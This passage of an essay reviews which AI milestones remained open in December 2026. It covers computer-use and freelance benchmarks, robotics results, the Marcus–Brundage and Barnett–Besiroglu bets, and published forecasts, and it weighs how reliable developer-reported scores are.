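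Doubling the number of years the experts forecast for those ten tasks would raise the order score from 62% to 79%. That correction is easy to find in hindsight, but it was far from obvious in 2016, when AlphaGo's recent win over Lee Sedol made games look like the area where AI was advancing fastest. Some of the game tasks may also remain unsolved because the leading laboratories moved on to language models. If so, the experts misjudged what people would work on as much as how difficult the tasks were.

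The correction doesn't change the 35-year forecast for the Putnam competition, because the error in that forecast has nothing to do with games or robots. The researchers ranked mathematics by how hard it is for people, and they placed the two mathematics tasks last of the 32.

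## Milestones still open in December 2026

Researchers in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2021, but no public result has clearly met that standard yet. Most of the other open milestones involve either physical work or computer tasks that take many hours, where one mistake can spoil the result.

### Computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

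Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the two scores based on them. Partial credit is the average score over all tasks, and full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent earns every point. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, independently, would earn 97% partial credit but complete only 44% of tasks. To complete 90%, it would need to meet each checkpoint 99.6% of the time.

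When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent earned 54.8% partial credit and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents clicked and coded well, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway and guessed instead of asking the user. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Partial credit has since risen a long way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model 89.3%, but on the offline part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, and without a figure for full completion. For earlier models, Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists both scores:

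| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |

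Sai scores six points higher than Muse Spark on partial credit but almost four points lower on full completion, so a ranking by partial credit can mislead anyone who wants finished work.

The test conditions also vary. *RSIAgent* (2026) used only the 82 offline tasks and counted one as zero after a setup failure, a choice that can change the score by 1.2 points. *LongHorizon-Harness* let its agent type commands as well as use the screen, and the same model did the tasks, simulated the user and helped with the grading. Model-based grading makes up about 12% of the benchmark's total score, which limits how much leniency could raise it.

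To reach 90% full completion on the whole benchmark, a system would have to finish 98 of the 108 tasks, and none has come close. If the rise from 20.6% to 32.0% took about three months and the odds of success kept growing at that rate, a system would pass around the end of 2027. These two results are a weak basis for a forecast, because the harness and the benchmark version both changed between them.

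### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000. According to Scale AI, which built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. The mean payment is $600, so a few large projects account for much of the money. The index counts all projects equally, so a system could automate 40% of them but earn a much smaller share of the total pay.

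The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent achieved 2.5% when the index launched, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% eight months later in an evaluation by the index's makers. Anthropic now lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Its table doesn't identify the evaluators, so the 41.3% should count as a developer's claim until the index's makers confirm it. If the evaluation covered all 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 35% to 48%.

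A 90% threshold would require a system to do far more than match professionals. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects and the evaluators declared no ties, each would win about half the time. Ties count in the AI's favour, so a system that matched the professionals should score at least 50%. Paying a second group of freelancers to do the same projects would give a proper human baseline.

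A logistic curve through the three record scores reaches 50% around January 2027 and 90% around September. But progress was much less steady than the curve suggests. Fable 5.1 had scored only 17.9%, so most of the recent gain came with a single new model.

### Projects that last for days

Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. It also cites a rule of thumb from METR that a model with an average success rate of 50% on a set of tasks always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle group, so even with unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier, the model would finish about 67% of the tasks.

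Anthropic's demonstrations involve much more work than METR's tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, with drivers, storage, a login screen and an installer. If 1,000 agents ran throughout, the project took about 22 agent-years. The claim comes from Anthropic alone, and one finished prototype doesn't show how often such projects fail or how well the result works.

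*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a more checkable criterion. An AI system must take an established open-source project with more than 500,000 lines of C code and rewrite all of it in Rust, a language that prevents many security faults. The new version must pass the project's entire existing test suite. After several months of use, the open-source community must also mostly agree that the software still does what it did before. The months of use matter because a test suite can miss faults. Ren and Khoja give this an 80% chance by the end of 2028.

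### Robots in factories and homes

RoboDojo is a public benchmark in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic ran the test itself and reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2, compared with 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's claim that the model outperformed "most" AI systems built specifically to control robots, so at least one specialised system presumably did as well or better. Anthropic also released a video of real robots unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, which shows that such tasks are possible but not how reliably the robots can do them.

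Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, PYMNTS reports. The figure appears to be DeepMind's own. A working factory is a better test than a simulation, but interpreting the result requires knowing how many parts the system sorted, how fast it worked and how often people stepped in. If 96% is the success rate per part, a line that handles 1,000 parts a day would have 40 errors a day, and 13% of 50-part kits would be entirely correct.

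*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) sets an unusually strict test for household robots. The robot must load an ordinary dishwasher, unload it and stack the dishes in a cabinet. It may take at most 120% of a person's average time, and fewer than 1% of full runs may include an error that could break a dish. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 runs in a row without such an error. Neither the RoboDojo score nor the Mercedes figure is evidence of such reliability.

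RoboCup, an international robotics competition, aims for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the winners of the most recent football World Cup, under the official rules, by the middle of the century, usually taken to mean 2050. Its organisers attach no probability to this goal. The humanoid robots currently play against each other, so they have no record against professional players from which to extrapolate. The goal also doesn't specify how heavy or strong the robots may be, and the champions would have to agree to play against machines that could injure them.

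### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks, none of which involves physical action. Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. However, both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only determines who picks the charities.

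A panel acceptable to both sides will judge the tasks, with broad discretion and months to decide if needed. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible at modest cost, and the figures suggested in the terms are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has attempted it. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but the judges may accept some tailoring to each task.

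The panel has not ruled on anything yet, so the status column below is an assessment of the public evidence.

| Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists, jokes and characters' motives, and summarise it without inventing anything | Undecided; depends on a test with unseen films |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Undecided; depends on a test with new novels |
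| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Undecided; depends on the judges' standard |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown; strong on ARC-AGI-3, weak on harder levels of *Slay the Spire* |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Progress, but no agreed pass |
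| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents write programs of that length, but bugs remain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no help | Not shown; new results in mathematics and cryptography may support a claim |
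| Convert arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close, but not shown on the required 20 papers |

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark for the legal task that gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Since no pass rate can exceed 100%, Fable 5.2 must have failed more than half of the assignments, and Astra may also have failed many.

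The proof task is more precise than the others because its authors clarified it after a mathematician raised concerns. A system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into computer-checkable form. The papers must rely mainly on results already in computer-checked libraries. Business Today reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 agents converted an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That proof is probably harder than most of the papers the judges would choose, but one success doesn't show that a system could convert all 20.

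Brundage has to win at least one of the three tasks that look hardest (the books, the screenplays and the discovery), because the rest of the list would give him only seven. If each of those seven had an independent 95% chance, he would win all of them about 70% of the time. The judges' discretion therefore matters most for literary quality and scientific importance, where competent people disagree.

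In the comments under Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader objected that a single lucky brief could count as success. The terms require reliability for novels and code, but not for briefs. In another discussion, about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer that gave considerations on each side.

### Marcus's five tasks for 2029

The ten tasks grew partly out of an earlier challenge. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Other people raised the stake to $500,000 within about a week, but Musk had not replied by then.

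Four of the five tasks match ones in the later bet: understanding films, understanding novels, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting proofs. Their status is the same as in the table above. The fifth is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and no public result shows a robot doing this. Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the five in 2029, and he later clarified that one system has to do all three.

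A system could therefore beat the challenge without cooking. It also wouldn't need to write a prize-worthy book, so these terms are easier for the AI side than those of the 2027 bet, and they allow two more years.

### What became of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

The dishwasher test was one of seven events in a bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022. They bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by 1 January 2026, and one person accepted, with each side staking $500. They offered the same bet for 1 January 2030 at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, and a second person accepted, staking $1,500 against their $500.

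| Event | Status |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Unclear; a high average doesn't reveal the lowest subject score |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Unclear; needs a cost estimate by the bet's own method |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Reached in May 2024, unless contamination disqualifies the score |
| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer each | Unclear; developers now favour newer tests |
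| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes | Open |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Open |

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, before either of the two clearest events had happened. Both expected to lose, and later results in mathematics confirmed their forecasts. If the MATH score counts, two events had occurred by the first deadline, which decides both versions of the bet. In a retrospective, Barnett called the predictions "quite poor" and was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet against them.

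The Tesla condition requires Tesla itself to publish an error rate that includes mistakes a human driver prevented. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* quotes Musk as saying in November 2025 that Tesla was "within a few months" of solving unsupervised driving. Even a car that drove without supervision would not meet the condition until Tesla published that error rate.

Both events that involve physical machines remain open, while at least two of the other five have happened. This fits the view that physical tasks come late, but the two physical events also require much greater reliability. A robot has to avoid errors in more than 99% of runs, whereas a model could pass MATH with nearly one in ten answers wrong.

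### Predictions due by the end of 2026

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja gave a 60% chance that, by the end of November 2026, AI systems would forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than most trained people working without AI. Beating superforecasters would also count, as would a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting platform's on a representative set of questions. These standards differ in difficulty, since a system might beat most trained individuals but not a platform's combined forecast.

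The deadline has passed, but the written criteria don't include a judge, a set of questions, or a rule on whether the forecast events must have happened by the deadline. For example, a system that made excellent forecasts in November about events in March could not be scored until March. Without a shared contest that meets one of the standards, the prediction is best treated as unresolved.

Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance that AI would be able to spot touch-move violations in chess videos by the end of December. Under the touch-move rule, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if a legal move exists. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of the cases that people consider ambiguous. Testers must also have had ample opportunity to find videos that fool it.

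No public result has clearly met these conditions so far. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, but this task requires a system to judge whether a hand touched a piece on purpose. The task also has little commercial value, so it may stay open because nobody tests it rather than because it is too difficult. The prediction is about what AI will be able to do, but it requires public testing, so an untested ability wouldn't count.

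### Forecasts with different definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Wiblin puts the recent doubling time of the 50% horizon at four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in the spring to about six hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in early 2027. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks support a slower forecast, because the 80% horizon estimated from them barely changed between March and October.

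Other forecasts concern different achievements. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI could slip just because nobody runs one of the four required tests. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", which could replace the whole programming staff of an AI company. A system could have an eight-hour horizon, or pass all of Metaculus's tests, without being able to do that. AI Impacts' latest survey gives a median of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could also replace the programmers, so an automated coder can't arrive after them.

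Ren and Khoja give probabilities for fixed dates instead of median dates. If they give an event a 65% chance by the end of 2027, their median date for it must be earlier than that. The table uses such dates where they exist and rough judgment where they don't. Matching letters mark four pairs whose order is in dispute:

- **A:** Ren and Khoja expect remote AI workers that can handle weeks of work by the end of 2027. The Institute's median expert expects reliable eight-hour tasks, which such workers would presumably need to manage, only by 2030. This is mainly a disagreement about pace, but combining the two forecasts puts the harder milestone first.
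- **B:** Brundage's stake implies that AI will do eight of the ten tasks before the date Ren and Khoja give for the Rust rewrite. If Marcus wins, the rewrite could easily come first.
- **C:** The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected laundry decades before routine proofs of publishable theorems. Ren and Khoja expect a top-quality paper in number theory by the end of 2029, while laundry is still open.
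- **D:** If football counts as a task, the survey's median of 2042 for every task implies that robots will beat the champions by then, eight years before RoboCup's target.

| Milestone and criterion | Latest result | Forecast | Whose forecast | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match freelancers: 50% on the Remote Labor Index, confirmed by its makers | 41.3%, listed by Anthropic | Early 2027 | Curve through three scores | |
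| Spot touch-move violations: under 1% of blatant cases missed | No agreed score | 40% by end of 2026 | Ren and Khoja | |
| Use a computer: 90% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 | 32.0%, reported by Meta | Around end of 2027 | Rough extrapolation | |
| Do eight-hour tasks: METR horizon at 80% success | 1.5 hours in spring 2026 | 2028; 2030 | Superforecasters; experts | A |
| Work remotely like a new employee, including projects that last weeks | No agreed score | 65% by end of 2027 | Ren and Khoja | A |
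| Do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No rulings yet | About 91% by end of 2027, if his stake reflects his odds; Marcus bets against | Brundage | B |
| Rewrite 500,000 lines of C in Rust and pass all existing tests | Smaller rewrites only | 80% by end of 2028 | Ren and Khoja | B |
| Write a number theory paper worthy of a top journal, for at most $100,000 of computing | Ambiguous in Cotra's August verdict | 85% by end of 2029 | Ren and Khoja | C |
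| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | No clear pass | 2021, missed | Researchers surveyed in 2016 | C |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | No clear pass | Not in 2029 | Marcus | |
| Build a habitable house with robots alone | No clear pass | 75% by end of 2033 | Ren and Khoja | |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Not reached | 2042 | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | D |
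| Beat the football World Cup winners with humanoid robots | No match against professionals | 2050, an aim | RoboCup | D |
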